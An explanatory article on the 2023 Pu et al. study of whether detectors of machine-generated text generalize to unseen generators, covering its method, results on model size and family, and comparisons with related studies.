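# Do detectors of machine-generated text work on models they were not trained on? The 2023 study by Tianxing He and colleagues

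## What question did the study ask, and why was it open?

Machine-generated text detection is the task of deciding whether a person or a language model wrote a given text. Wu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on LLM-Generated Text Detection*, define it as a classification task in which a program called a detector returns 1 if a language model produced the text and 0 if a human did. They cite several experiments in which human readers did only slightly better than guessing. Schools want detectors to catch undisclosed use of AI in essays, and others want them to find spam and disinformation.

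Most detectors learn from examples of human writing and of text from the language models, or generators, that exist at the time. They may then be used on text from a generator that did not exist when their training ended. Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) give a recent example in *Hitting a Moving Target*. After the release of GPT 5.4 on March 5, 2026, they had the model rewrite abstracts of scientific papers and ran the results through Pangram, a commercial detector. Pangram labelled 34% of them as written or assisted by AI, although it was nearly perfect on older models. Its performance improved considerably after an update in May. Pangram's own figure for GPT 5.4 at the time was 99.5%. Ren and colleagues could not explain the difference, but suggest the length of the texts or their own choice of prompt and data as possible reasons.

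In *On the Zero-Shot Generalization of Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Pu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked how well a detector performs on text from a generator it was not trained on. They trained a separate detector on the output of each of 13 language models, from GPT-1 to GPT-4, and tested it on the other 12. A detector trained on a mid-sized model usually also worked on the larger version of that model. No detector worked on all the generators, and detectors trained without any text from GPT-3 or GPT-4 failed on both.

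Xiao Pu, Jingyu Zhang, Xiaochuang Han, Yulia Tsvetkov and Tianxing He published the study in December 2023 in the Findings of EMNLP, a volume that accompanies a large conference on language processing. Pu was then at Peking University, Zhang at Johns Hopkins University, and the other three at the University of Washington. Tianxing He, the last author, took his PhD at MIT and did postdoctoral work under Tsvetkov. Since September 2024 he has been an assistant professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, where he works on AI safety and on AI-driven simulation and games.

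### Supervised detectors

A supervised detector is a classifier trained on labelled examples of human and machine text. Its builder usually starts with a pretrained text encoder, a neural network that has learned from large amounts of ordinary text to turn a passage into numbers reflecting its wording and meaning. The builder adds a small classifier on top and fine-tunes the network, adjusting it on the labelled examples until its answers match the labels. Given a new passage, the detector estimates the probability that a machine wrote it and labels it machine-written if that probability is above a cut-off, often 0.5.

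The encoder in the 2023 study was ELECTRA. In *ELECTRA*, Clark, Luong and colleagues (2020) trained it with the help of a small auxiliary network, which replaces about 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a human text with plausible substitutes. The encoder then has to predict whether each token is the original or a replacement. After this pretraining, Clark and colleagues discard the auxiliary network and add a simple classifier for whatever task comes next. The pretraining is already close to detection because the encoder learns to tell human word choices from machine ones, although it judges single words inside human sentences and a detector has to judge whole passages.

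Wu and colleagues report that fine-tuned encoders average 95% accuracy within their own domains but do worse on unseen data, because they overfit to their training text or to the model that wrote it. This can happen because fine-tuning rewards any feature that separates the human examples from the machine-generated ones, whether that feature is common to all language models or specific to one. A high score on text from the model used in training doesn't show which kind of feature the detector learned.

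### Training-free detectors

A training-free detector uses no labelled examples. It relies on the probabilities that a language model assigns to every possible next token at each step when generating text. The log probability of a passage is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities of the tokens that actually occur in it. The simplest training-free detectors flag a passage when its average log probability per token is high, because models tend to produce text to which they assign a high probability.

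Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, improved on this by comparing a passage with slightly reworded copies of itself. Their method, DetectGPT, first computes the log probability of the passage under the model that may have written it. A second model, T5, then makes the copies: random two-word stretches drop out until 15% of the words are missing, and T5 fills the gaps. The suspected model scores each copy, and the detector calculates

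d(x) = log p(x) − average of log p(x′)

where x is the passage, x′ is a reworded copy and p is the probability under the suspected model. Mitchell and colleagues divide d by the standard deviation of the copies' scores, which helps slightly, and flag the passage if the result exceeds a threshold. Accuracy kept improving up to about 100 copies per passage and then levelled off.

The method rests on the hypothesis that a passage generated by a model tends to sit near a local peak of that model's probability, so almost any small change lowers its probability. A human writer chose the words for other reasons, so rewording a human passage may raise or lower the probability. Suppose a passage has a log probability of −300. If its reworded copies average −320, the drop of 20 suggests that the model wrote it, but if they average −301, a human probably did.

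DetectGPT needs the generator's probabilities, though not samples of its text. In early 2023, OpenAI provided these probabilities through its paid interface to GPT-3 but not through ChatGPT. A different model can score the passage instead. Mitchell and colleagues tested this with every pairing of three models, and detection was best when the scoring model and the generator were the same. So this approach also has difficulty with a new generator, especially if its developer keeps the probabilities private. The method is also slow because it has to score the passage and all of its copies to reach each verdict.

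### Two meanings of "zero-shot"

Mitchell and colleagues call DetectGPT "zero-shot" because it doesn't learn from any human or machine samples. Pu and colleagues use the word differently in their title, and their appendix warns about the difference. They trained their detectors on thousands of labelled texts, but none from the generator used in the test. They use "zero-shot generalization" to mean a supervised detector's success on text from such a held-out generator.

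The two properties are independent. DetectGPT is zero-shot in its own sense even when the user knows which model to suspect and has full access to its probabilities, so nothing about the generator is new. Sandhan, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust LLM Detectors?*, avoid the ambiguity by calling methods like DetectGPT training-free. They treat supervised and training-free detection as the two dominant approaches and find both brittle, because supervised detectors overfit to the quirks of particular models and training-free ones depend heavily on the choice of scoring model.

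The term "zero-shot" has since gained another use. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) give a leading language model one document and an instruction to judge who wrote it. They call this prompt zero-shot because it contains no examples. The method also requires no access to any model's probabilities, and the best models now match trained detectors when used this way.

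### How to score a detector

If a detector checks 100 human texts and 100 machine texts, and flags 90 of the machine texts and 5 of the human ones, its true positive rate, the share of machine texts that it flags, is 90%. Its false positive rate, the share of human texts that it wrongly flags, is 5%. Its accuracy is the share of all texts that it labels correctly. Here it labels 90 machine texts and 95 human texts correctly, which is 185 out of 200, or 92.5%.

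Accuracy doesn't distinguish between missing machine texts and wrongly flagging human ones. A detector that catches 90 of 100 machine texts and wrongly flags 5 of 100 human ones scores 92.5%. One that catches all 100 machine texts but wrongly flags 15 human ones gets the same score, with three times as many false accusations. Accuracy also depends on the mix of texts. Pu and colleagues, who report accuracy, used equal numbers of human and machine texts, so a detector that labeled every text "human" would score 50%. Real collections are rarely so balanced. Among 1,000 essays of which 10 are machine-written, the first detector would catch 9 of the 10 and wrongly flag about 50 of the rest.

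All three measures assume a fixed cut-off, but AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. Mitchell and colleagues explain it as the probability that a randomly chosen machine text gets a higher detection score than a randomly chosen human text. In the example there are 100 × 100 = 10,000 ways to pair a machine text with a human one, and if the machine text scores higher in 9,500 of them, the AUROC is 0.95. Random guessing would give about 0.5. A detector can have a high AUROC and poor accuracy on the same texts if it ranks them well but its cut-off is in the wrong place. This can easily happen with a new generator, whose texts may all score lower than the old generator's but still higher than human writing.

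### Why the answer was not known

Pu and colleagues give two reasons for asking their question, the first of which is cost. Training a detector on a generator takes thousands of samples of the generator's text, and the largest models were either too big for an ordinary graphics processor or available only for a fee. The group's own GPT-4 samples cost about $450, and it left out the versions of Meta's LLaMA above 13 billion parameters because they would not fit on its hardware. If a detector trained on a smaller model also worked on a larger one, much of this expense would be unnecessary.

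Their second reason is the number of models. New language models were appearing quickly, and a detector in real use has to handle text from many of them, including some its builders have never sampled. Test collections were already becoming outdated. Wu and colleagues judged that TuringBench, a 2021 collection with text from 19 generators, had become less suitable for training and testing current detectors. New models have kept appearing since. Desai and colleagues tested 72 models from 13 developers, only a selection of the leading ones, all released between July 2024 and November 2026.

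Most earlier studies tested a detector on text from the same generator that had supplied its training text. Such a test measures how well the detector has learned one model's writing, but gives little idea of how well it will work when the next model comes out.

There were exceptions, with mixed results. Pu and colleagues credit Artidoro Pagnoni, Martin Graciarena and Tsvetkov, their own co-author, with showing in 2022 that trained detectors get worse under several realistic conditions, though with a narrower and older range of generators. *MAGE*, a benchmark from May 2023, included tests on unseen models, and most of its detectors did poorly. GLTR, an older statistical tool, had an AUROC of 0.65, but a detector built on the pretrained encoder Longformer reached 0.95. Mitchell and colleagues also got relevant results as a by-product of their comparison with supervised methods, when they took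 detectors that OpenAI had trained on GPT-2 text and tested them on passages from the much larger GPT-3. The larger detector had an AUROC of 0.92 on news but only 0.71 on answers to medical questions.

These results showed that detectors sometimes work on new generators, but not always. It was still unclear which generators a given detector would work on, and whether a model's size or developer mattered. Answering that requires training a separate detector on each generator and testing it on all the others, using the same kind of text throughout so that the effect of changing the subject isn't confused with the effect of changing the generator. Researchers still use this design. *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (2026) calls it cross-model testing and applies it to seven language models, with separate tests for a change of prompt and a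 change of dataset.

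## What did the experiment do, and what did it find?

### The texts and the detectors

Pu and colleagues collected text from 13 generators. Seven came from OpenAI: GPT-1, four sizes of GPT-2 (small, medium, large and XL), GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) and GPT-4. Four came from the open-source group EleutherAI: three sizes of GPT-Neo and the larger GPT-J. The other two were versions of Meta's LLaMA with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and their count is the usual measure of its size.

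The human texts came from three domains: news articles, film reviews from the website IMDb, and Wikipedia. The group drew 5,000 human texts at random from each domain and gave the first 20 tokens of each text to every generator, which wrote a continuation. This produced 195,000 machine texts. Because each machine text continues the opening of a human one, the human and machine texts cover the same subjects, and a detector can't succeed just by learning which topics machines write about.

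The generators chose each token by nucleus sampling with p = 0.96. This method keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 96%, discards the rest, and draws the next token at random from those it kept.

The group cut every text to about 120 tokens, or roughly 90 English words. Equal lengths matter because a detector can otherwise learn to classify texts by their length. In a Kazakh study, *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (Ozaman, 2026), the machine texts used for training were shorter than the human ones. One fine-tuned detector wrongly flagged 7.6% of full human passages, but 24.4% of human passages cut to their first 50 words. Ozaman attributes the increase partly to the difference in length between the human and machine training texts.

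Pu and colleagues trained a separate detector for each generator in each domain by fine-tuning the ELECTRA-large encoder. They used 80% of the texts for training, 10% for development and 10% for testing, so each detector learned from about 4,000 human and 4,000 machine texts, and each test set had about 500 of each. Training for more than one pass through the texts barely helped. On text from the generator they had been trained on, the detectors had an average accuracy of 94.1% for news, 96.2% for film reviews and 94.9% for Wikipedia.

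### How Acc-Gap works

The study's main measure, Acc-Gap, is the accuracy that a detector loses because its training text came from a different generator:

Acc-Gap = Acc_N(D_N) − Acc_N(D_M)

D_M is the detector trained on generator M, D_N is the detector trained on generator N, and Acc_N is accuracy on N's test set, which is half N's texts and half human texts. If D_N labels 94% of that set correctly and D_M labels 70% correctly, the gap is 24 percentage points.

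A gap near zero means D_M works about as well on N's text as a detector built for N. A negative gap means D_M works better. Pu and colleagues generally expected positive gaps, since only D_N was trained on N's text, but several of their gaps were negative. They counted a detector as generalizing to N when the gap was below a threshold of 1, 2 or 4 points, and as generalizing poorly when it was above 20 points.

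A small gap doesn't guarantee good detection, because if D_N is itself poor, D_M can match it and still miss many texts. The high average accuracies suggest that this was not a common problem in the study.

### From smaller models to larger ones

In all three domains, a detector trained on text from the smaller of two related models usually worked on text from the larger one. The table gives the Acc-Gap for four pairs, in percentage points. "Small to large" means the detector was trained on the smaller model's text and tested on the larger model's.

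| Pair | News, small to large | News, large to small | Reviews, small to large | Reviews, large to small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 and GPT-4 | 3.64 | 5.46 | 1.47 | 5.48 |
| LLaMA 7B and 13B | −1.11 | 1.18 | −1.50 | 1.47 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B and 2.7B | 0.04 | 2.16 | −2.31 | 3.41 |
| GPT-2 large and XL | −4.40 | 4.94 | −0.02 | 0.32 |

On GPT-4's news texts, the GPT-3 detector was 3.64 points less accurate than the GPT-4 detector. On GPT-3's news texts, the GPT-4 detector was 5.46 points less accurate than the GPT-3 detector. The GPT-2 large detector was 4.40 points more accurate than the GPT-2 XL detector on XL's news texts, while the XL detector was 4.94 points less accurate than the large detector on large's texts. In all eight comparisons, the gap was smaller when the detector was trained on the smaller model's text.

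Pu and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, because people generally consider larger models' text better. They report that detectors based on ALBERT, another pretrained encoder, also transfer well from smaller models to larger ones, but they give no figures.

They conjecture that a smaller model makes errors similar to those of the larger one, but over a wider range. A detector trained on the smaller model would then learn most of the signs it needs to detect the larger one's text, while a detector trained on the larger model would have no examples of some of the smaller one's errors. They did not test this, but they suggest that future work could examine which features of a text the detectors rely on.

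*Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* comes closest to such a test. It correlates detectors' accuracy on other models' text with changes in 80 linguistic features. The strongest overall correlations were moderate, at 0.42 for past-tense verbs with one encoder and 0.39 for the pronoun "it" with another (1 would be perfect). This fits the idea that detectors work across models that produce similar text. But a correlation doesn't prove that the detectors use those features, and the study did not measure whether smaller models make more varied errors.

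The table also allows a simpler explanation, which is that one detector was better than the other overall. In five of the eight comparisons, the small-to-large gap is negative and the large-to-small gap is positive, which means that the smaller model's detector was more accurate on the text of both models. The two gaps are also often similar in size, such as −1.50 and 1.47. One would expect this if, for example, one detector wrongly flagged fewer human texts, which would raise its accuracy in both tests. More varied training text could produce a better detector, as the conjecture implies. A lucky training run could too, although the smaller model's detector would have had to have the luckier run all five times.

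Repeating the same fine-tuning procedure gives a somewhat different detector each time, because the new classifier starts from random values and the training texts come in random order. Pu and colleagues give results for only one detector per generator and domain. They checked their gaps by bootstrapping: they created 100 virtual test sets, each by drawing texts at random from the original set with repeats allowed, then calculated the gap on each and applied a one-sided t-test at the 5% level. Because the detectors stay the same throughout, the bootstrap measures how much a gap depends on the choice of test texts, but not how much it would change after another training run.

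It is hard to say how large that change would be, because it varies greatly between tasks. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a similar encoder, five times on each of 13 tasks. The standard deviation of its accuracy was 0.07 points for recognising duplicate questions, but 18 points on a small collection of problems about whether one sentence follows from another. Ozaman trained three detectors by the same recipe, and they caught between 89.3% and 99.8% of the text from familiar generators. The accuracies in the 2023 study probably varied less, because Ozaman's detectors used a strict threshold meant to allow only 1% false positives, where small differences in scores can matter a great deal.

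With test sets of about 1,000 texts, an accuracy of 94% also has a margin of error of about 1.5 points in either direction. The LLaMA gaps of 1.1 to 1.5 points are therefore too small to show that one detector is better than the other, but they support the claim that the 7B detector works on 13B text.

In three of the four pairs, the larger model is only about twice the size of the smaller one. LLaMA goes from 7 to 13 billion parameters, GPT-Neo from 1.3 to 2.7 billion, and GPT-2 from about 0.8 to 1.5 billion. Success across such small differences gives little reason to expect that a detector trained on a model with 1 billion parameters would work on one with 100 billion. GPT-3 and GPT-4 are further apart in ability, but Pu and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-3 is not strictly a smaller version of GPT-4. They treat the two as a pair because both come from OpenAI and the results consistently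 link them. This pair therefore shows that a detector trained on one OpenAI model can work on its successor, but not that model size explains why.

### Why GPT-3 and GPT-4 stood apart

No detector worked on all 13 generators. GPT-3's text was especially hard to detect. Apart from the detector trained on that text, only the GPT-4 detector came within 20 points of the best possible match. Pu and colleagues describe GPT-3 and GPT-4 as "isolated" from the other families.

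A shared developer can't fully explain this, because OpenAI also made GPT-1 and GPT-2, and detectors trained on those models failed on GPT-3. Another possible reason, which the study did not test, is instruction tuning. This is extra training, often based on human feedback, that teaches a model to follow requests. OpenAI had tuned text-davinci-003 and GPT-4 this way, while the other 11 generators were base models, trained only to predict the next token.

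Size may also have mattered, because GPT-3 and GPT-4 were much larger than the other generators. The study included no small instruction-tuned model, which would have helped separate the effect of tuning from that of size.

### One detector for many generators

Since no single detector covered every generator, Pu and colleagues tried combining them. In one approach, they had all 13 detectors label each text and took the majority label. Averaging the detectors' probabilities gave almost the same results. They also tried data mixing, training one new detector on the pooled text of all the generators, and then repeated the training without the text of certain models. The table shows accuracy on news, in percent.

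| Method | Average over 13 generators | GPT-4 | GPT-3 | LLaMA 13B | LLaMA 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 81.1 | 50.6 | 52.9 | 58.8 | 61.6 |
| Data mixing, all generators | 88.0 | 88.2 | 87.0 | 84.5 | 86.0 |
| Without the larger model of each pair | 88.2 | 85.9 | 87.5 | 83.6 | 86.1 |
| Without GPT-3 and GPT-4 | 79.5 | 42.7 | 52.3 | 83.5 | 83.7 |
| Without either LLaMA model | 91.6 | 93.2 | 91.4 | 80.8 | 82.6 |

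Voting was barely more accurate than chance on GPT-4's text, probably because most of the 13 detectors failed to detect it and outvoted the few that succeeded. Using data mixing instead raised the accuracy to 88.2%. On film reviews, the same change raised it from 52.0% to 94.4%.

The pooled detector covered more generators, but it scored lower than detectors trained for a single generator did on that generator's text. On news, the single-generator detectors averaged 94.1%, 6 points more than the pooled detector. On film reviews, the difference was only about 2 points, at 96.2% against 94.3%.

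To test whether a detector needs the more expensive samples, the group removed the text of GPT-4, LLaMA 13B, GPT-Neo 2.7B and GPT-2 XL from the training data. Accuracy on GPT-4's news texts fell by only 2.3 points, to 85.9%, and on film reviews it stayed at 94.4%, so GPT-3's text was a good substitute for GPT-4's in this experiment. The worst results for any generator were 83.6% on news and 92.7% on reviews, both for LLaMA 13B.

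When the group removed both GPT-3 and GPT-4 from the training text, the detector still learned from 11 generators, but its accuracy on news fell to 52.3% for GPT-3 and 42.7% for GPT-4. On film reviews, it was 62.6% for GPT-3 and 62.8% for GPT-4. Training on many generators did not help when none of them was similar enough to the new one.

Removing both LLaMA models from the training data did much less damage. Accuracy was again lowest on LLaMA 13B, at 80.8% for news and 89.8% for reviews, so the detector learned most of what it needed to recognise LLaMA's text from the other 11 generators' text. Average accuracy on news rose from 88.0% to 91.6%, and accuracy on GPT-4 rose from 88.2% to 93.2%. Pu and colleagues do not explain this improvement. LLaMA's news texts may be so close to human writing that a detector trained to flag them makes more mistakes on other texts, but part of the difference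 could also come from a better training run.

### How accuracy can fall below chance

The 42.7% on GPT-4's news texts is 7.3 points below the score expected from random guessing on a balanced test, too large a gap to result from an unlucky selection of 1,000 test texts. Pu and colleagues don't break the figure down, but their published averages can be used to estimate how many GPT-4 texts the detector caught. The following calculation is not from their paper and assumes that the test sets of all 13 generators contain the same human texts, as the design suggests.

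On a balanced test, accuracy is the mean of the success rates on human and machine text:

accuracy on N = (h + t_N) / 2

Here h is the share of human texts that the detector correctly labels human, and t_N is its true positive rate on generator N.

1. The detector's average accuracy over 13 generators was 79.5%, so the 13 accuracies add up to 13 × 79.5 = 1,033.5.
2. GPT-4, GPT-3 and the two LLaMA models account for 42.7 + 52.3 + 83.5 + 83.7 = 262.2. That leaves 771.3 for the other nine generators, an average of 85.7%.
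3. For those nine, h plus the average true positive rate is 2 × 85.7 = 171.4%. A true positive rate can't exceed 100%, so h must be at least 71.4%.
4. For GPT-4, h plus the true positive rate is 2 × 42.7 = 85.4%. Since h is at least 71.4%, the true positive rate is at most 85.4 − 71.4 = 14.0%.

The detector therefore caught at most about 14% of GPT-4's news texts. A true positive rate can't be negative, so by the same sum h was at most 85.4%, and the detector wrongly flagged at least 14.6% of the human texts. Its accuracy was below 50% because it flagged human writing more often than GPT-4's.

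A badly placed cut-off can't produce this result by itself. If GPT-4's texts had been more likely than human ones to score above any given cut-off, accuracy would have stayed at 50% or higher. Instead, human texts were more likely to score above the cut-off used, because the features that the detector had learned to treat as signs of a machine were less common or weaker in GPT-4's news texts than in human ones.

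The same steps give a true positive rate of between 19% and 33% for GPT-3 on news, and between 26% and 38% for GPT-4 on film reviews. So even where the accuracy was 62.8%, the detector missed most of the machine-generated texts.

### Short continuations

All these results are for passages of about 120 tokens, and some detectors need more text. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, tested Binoculars, a detector that needs no training and compares the probabilities two language models assign to a passage. At a false positive rate of about 5%, it detected 29% of machine-generated texts with 100 tokens and 59% of those with 200.

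Supervised detectors seem to need less text when they have been trained on the generator's output. In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026), a detector based on RoBERTa had an AUROC of 0.874 on academic texts of 25 characters, and of nearly 1 from 175 characters onwards. A passage of 120 tokens has roughly 500 characters, so this result is consistent with the high accuracy of the 2023 detectors on familiar generators. It is unclear whether the detectors that failed on GPT-3 and GPT-4 would have done better with a whole article, since Pu and colleagues tested only one length.

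All of their machine texts were also continuations of human-written openings. Someone who uses a chatbot for an essay or a review is more likely to give it an instruction, and the result may have a different structure and tone. The paper does not describe how the group prompted GPT-4, a chat model, to continue a text from its first 20 tokens. The wording of that prompt could have affected how closely GPT-4's text resembled that of the base models.

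## Do other studies agree about model size and family?

Pu and colleagues found that detectors usually transfer well from a smaller model to a larger one. Four years earlier, OpenAI seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. For *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues trained detectors on text from all four sizes of GPT-2 and tested each one on every size. They concluded that training on a larger model's text helps a detector recognise smaller models, while training on a smaller model's text makes it worse at recognising larger ones.

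Their detectors used the encoder RoBERTa-large. Each test set had 5,000 human texts from web pages and 5,000 GPT-2 texts, cut to 510 tokens. The table shows accuracy in percent for three of the four training sizes, with nucleus sampling in both training and testing.

| Trained on | Tested on 124M | Tested on 355M | Tested on 774M | Tested on 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124M | 99.3 | 96.6 | 90.9 | 79.3 |
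| 774M | 98.4 | 97.9 | 97.9 | 95.7 |
| 1.5B | 96.9 | 96.7 | 96.6 | 96.0 |

Pu and colleagues call the 774M and 1.5B models GPT-2 large and XL, so Acc-Gap allows a direct comparison. On the 1.5B model's text, the 774M detector was 0.3 points less accurate than the 1.5B model's own detector. In the other direction, the gap was 1.3 points. With 10,000 test texts, the margin of error is about 0.4 points, so the first gap is close to zero and the second is probably real. The two studies agree that detectors for this pair transfer both ways, and slightly better from the smaller model to the larger.

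The two directions differ more when the models are further apart in size. From 124M to 1.5B parameters, a twelvefold increase, the gap was 16.7 points, compared with 2.4 in the other direction. From 124M to 774M, it was 7.0 points, compared with 0.9. Three of the four pairs in the 2023 study differ in size by a factor of about two, so its main finding is compatible with OpenAI's figures but doesn't extend to size differences this large.

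### Longer steps in size

Antoun, Sagot and Seddah (2023) covered a much wider range in *From Text to Source*, with about 50 openly available models of up to 70 billion parameters. Each model continued the first 10 words of web pages, writing up to 256 tokens. For each model, they fine-tuned the encoder DeBERTa on 800 machine texts and 800 human ones. They repeated the training with five random seeds and averaged the AUROC, so a single lucky run affects their results less than it affects those of Pu and colleagues.

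Like OpenAI, Antoun and colleagues found that larger models were generally harder to detect, especially for detectors trained on small models. They also found that detectors trained only on very large models did worse on small ones. Some generators did not fit the pattern. Detectors trained on the 160-million-parameter Pythia or the 2.7-billion-parameter OPT did worse overall, while training on the 6.7-billion-parameter Cerebras-GPT produced a better detector than training on other models of similar size.

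Sarvazyan, González and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, reached the more favourable conclusion that detectors transfer well across model sizes, except from 175 billion parameters down to 1 billion. They used three sizes of BLOOM, an open multilingual model, and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 series. Their 1B group combines text from BLOOM 1.7B and OpenAI's babbage, and the 7B group combines text from BLOOM 7.1B and curie. The 175B group contains only text from text-davinci-003, which Pu and colleagues call GPT-3.

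Sarvazyan (2023), in *Machine-Generated Text Detection and Attribution*, gives the scores as macro F1. The F1 score for machine text is the harmonic mean of two shares: how many of the texts flagged as machine-written really are, and how many of the machine texts the detector flags. Macro F1 averages this with the equivalent score for human text. For English texts and a DeBERTa detector, the results were:

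| Trained on | Tested on 1B | Tested on 7B | Tested on 175B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 93.2 | 91.4 | 90.7 |
| 7B | 87.4 | 85.2 | 92.2 |
| 175B | 72.6 | 81.6 | 92.1 |

The 1B detector came within 1.4 points of the 175B detector on the largest model's text, while the 175B detector fell 20.5 points short of the 1B detector on the 1B group's text. This is the reverse of the GPT-2 pattern, but it is weak evidence about size because the 175B detector was trained on no BLOOM text, and BLOOM generated about half of the machine texts in the 1B group. The 175B detector also had about half as much training text as the 1B detector. Sarvazyan mentions the missing BLOOM text as a possible cause of the poor transfer.

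The 1B and 7B groups make a fairer comparison, since each contains one model from each family. The 1B detector beat the 7B detector by about 6 points on both groups. Sarvazyan also built detectors on the multilingual encoder XLM-RoBERTa and on a small BLOOM model, and repeated the test in Spanish with a Spanish encoder in place of DeBERTa. Testing three base models in each language gave six combinations. In all six, the 1B detector did better on 7B text, relative to the detector trained on that text, than the 7B detector did on 1B text. In three of the six, the 1B detector was better on both groups, as the smaller model's detector often was in the 2023 study. This makes it less likely that lucky training runs fully explain the 2023 result, although the six combinations share the same generators.

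The models in the 7B group are four to seven times as large as their counterparts in the 1B group. GPT-2 774M is about six times as large as GPT-2 124M, yet transfer was worse, so the size ratio alone predicts transfer poorly. One possible reason is that the smallest GPT-2 makes crude errors that a detector can use to recognise its text, but that even a somewhat larger model no longer makes.

### Base models and chat models

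Instruction tuning makes model sizes harder to compare. Antoun and colleagues compared chat models, such as Vicuna and the chat versions of LLaMA 2, with their base models. Detectors trained on chat models' text were better at recognising other chat models than base models. Detectors trained on base models did well on both, which surprised the group. The detector trained on the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 Chat was an exception. It had the highest scores of all, though it did slightly worse on chat models. Antoun and colleagues suggest that this model was good at following the instruction to continue the given text.

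If the same asymmetry holds for OpenAI's models, it would help explain why the text-davinci-003 detector did so badly on the 1B group. The detector could have transferred poorly because text-davinci-003 is tuned and the 1B models are not, rather than because the 1B models are smaller.

It is harder to reconcile with the 2023 study, where detectors trained on base models failed on both GPT-3 and GPT-4. One difference is that Antoun and colleagues had the base version of every chat model they tested, whereas Pu and colleagues had no untuned relative of GPT-3 or GPT-4. Sarvazyan's 1B group included babbage, a small model from the GPT-3 series, and the detector trained on that group recognised text-davinci-003. If babbage was untuned, as its name suggests, instruction tuning alone doesn't prevent transfer. Training the detector on text from a closely related model may matter more.

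Larger tuned models are also not consistently harder to detect. Sarvazyan's 7B detector scored higher on text-davinci-003 than on its own group. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) took five detectors trained on ChatGPT's answers and tested them on five open models not used in training, with 1.1 to 13 billion parameters. The hardest to detect was Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, and the easiest was the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 Chat. The detectors mostly transferred well to the new models. The RoBERTa detector, for example, had an AUROC of 0.976 to 0.993 on answers from the collection used in training. Changing the question set lowered scores more, and the DeBERTa detector's AUROC fell to between 0.499 and 0.607.

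*Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* includes three instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, with 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. RoBERTa detectors trained and tested on text from the same model were 98.3%, 97.9% and 98.1% accurate on answers to questions. On scientific abstracts, accuracy fell slightly as size increased, from 99.5% to 99.3% and then 98.6%. With scores this high, an effect of size would be hard to see, but the results do show that a model can be five times as large without its text becoming much harder to recognise for a detector trained on it.

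### Sampling, text length and the choice of measure

The way a model samples its words can affect detection more than its size does. Besides nucleus sampling, Solaiman and colleagues tried top-k sampling, which draws each token from the 40 most probable ones, and unrestricted sampling from the full distribution. A detector trained on top-k text from the 1.5B model had an accuracy of 99.1% on other top-k text from that model, but 73.3% on its nucleus-sampled text and 50.2% on its unrestricted text, which is no better than guessing. The detector trained on nucleus samples generalized far better, scoring 96.4% on top-k text and 94.4% on unrestricted text.

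A mismatch of this kind can't explain the main disagreement about size, because Solaiman, Pu and Antoun and their colleagues each used the same sampling settings for training and testing in the relevant tests. The settings could still change how large the gaps are. Antoun and colleagues used beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and favours those with the highest overall probability, and further restricted the choice of tokens. They acknowledge that they didn't test other settings, and Pu and colleagues also used only one setting.

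Text length is unlikely to explain why Solaiman and colleagues found larger losses than the 2023 study. They found that accuracy rises with length, passing 90% at roughly 100 tokens, so their 510-token texts should have made detection easier than the 2023 study's 120-token texts. The 16.7-point gap might have been even wider on short passages.

The measure used matters more for interpretation. OpenAI's figures are accuracies, so a badly placed cut-off could explain part of the losses. Antoun and colleagues used AUROC, so the decline they found with increasing model size means that detectors got worse at ranking machine texts above human ones, which moving the cut-off would not fix.

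### When size refers to the detector

*Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues, 2023) studied detection methods that need no training. The "smaller" models in its title are those that supply the probabilities, so its claim is different from the small-to-large finding, though the two are easy to confuse. The study applied DetectGPT's comparison between a passage and its reworded copies, using 23 scoring models to detect text from 15 generators.

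OPT-125M, a small model from Meta, was the best all-round scoring model. Its AUROC on ChatGPT's text was 0.81, compared with 0.58 for the 6.7-billion-parameter version of OPT and 0.45 for the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. Averaged over the generators, OPT-125M came within 0.07 of the result a generator gets when it scores its own text. Partly trained models also did better than fully trained ones.

Mireshghallah and colleagues examined the scores to find out why. A scoring model tended to show the expected probability peak on text from models of its own size or larger, but not on text from smaller models, so a small scoring model covers a wider range of generators. The larger scoring models also gave human text higher probabilities, which reduced the contrast with machine text.

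This resembles the transfer from small to large in the 2023 study but has no direct bearing on it, because Pu and colleagues kept the same encoder throughout and changed the source of its training text. The advantage of small scoring models does not carry over to supervised detection. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-Specific Fine-Tuning for Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2026) describes an experiment in which 16 language models of different sizes learned to detect the text of their own families. The largest model in each family was the most accurate, though size brought only modest gains.

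### Model family

Most of the evidence suggests that detectors transfer less reliably between model families than between neighbouring sizes. In Sarvazyan's English experiment, a DeBERTa detector trained on BLOOM scored 95.0 on BLOOM text and 78.4 on GPT text. One trained on the GPT models scored 88.9 on GPT text and 85.3 on BLOOM text. On the other family's text, each detector scored about 10 points lower than the one trained on that family. The losses were larger in Spanish, where a detector built on MarIA, a Spanish encoder, fell from 96.3 on BLOOM to 67.4 on GPT. These losses may not be due to family alone, because the GPT group included a 175-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model, while the largest BLOOM model in the experiment had 7.1 billion parameters.

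Antoun and colleagues found no clear pattern between families. They think this is because most of their models learned from overlapping data, often a public collection called the Pile. An earlier result fits this explanation. Solaiman and colleagues report that a group at Facebook, led by Anton Bakhtin and Sam Gross, found that detectors transferred well between models of similar size trained on similar data, but much worse when the data differed.

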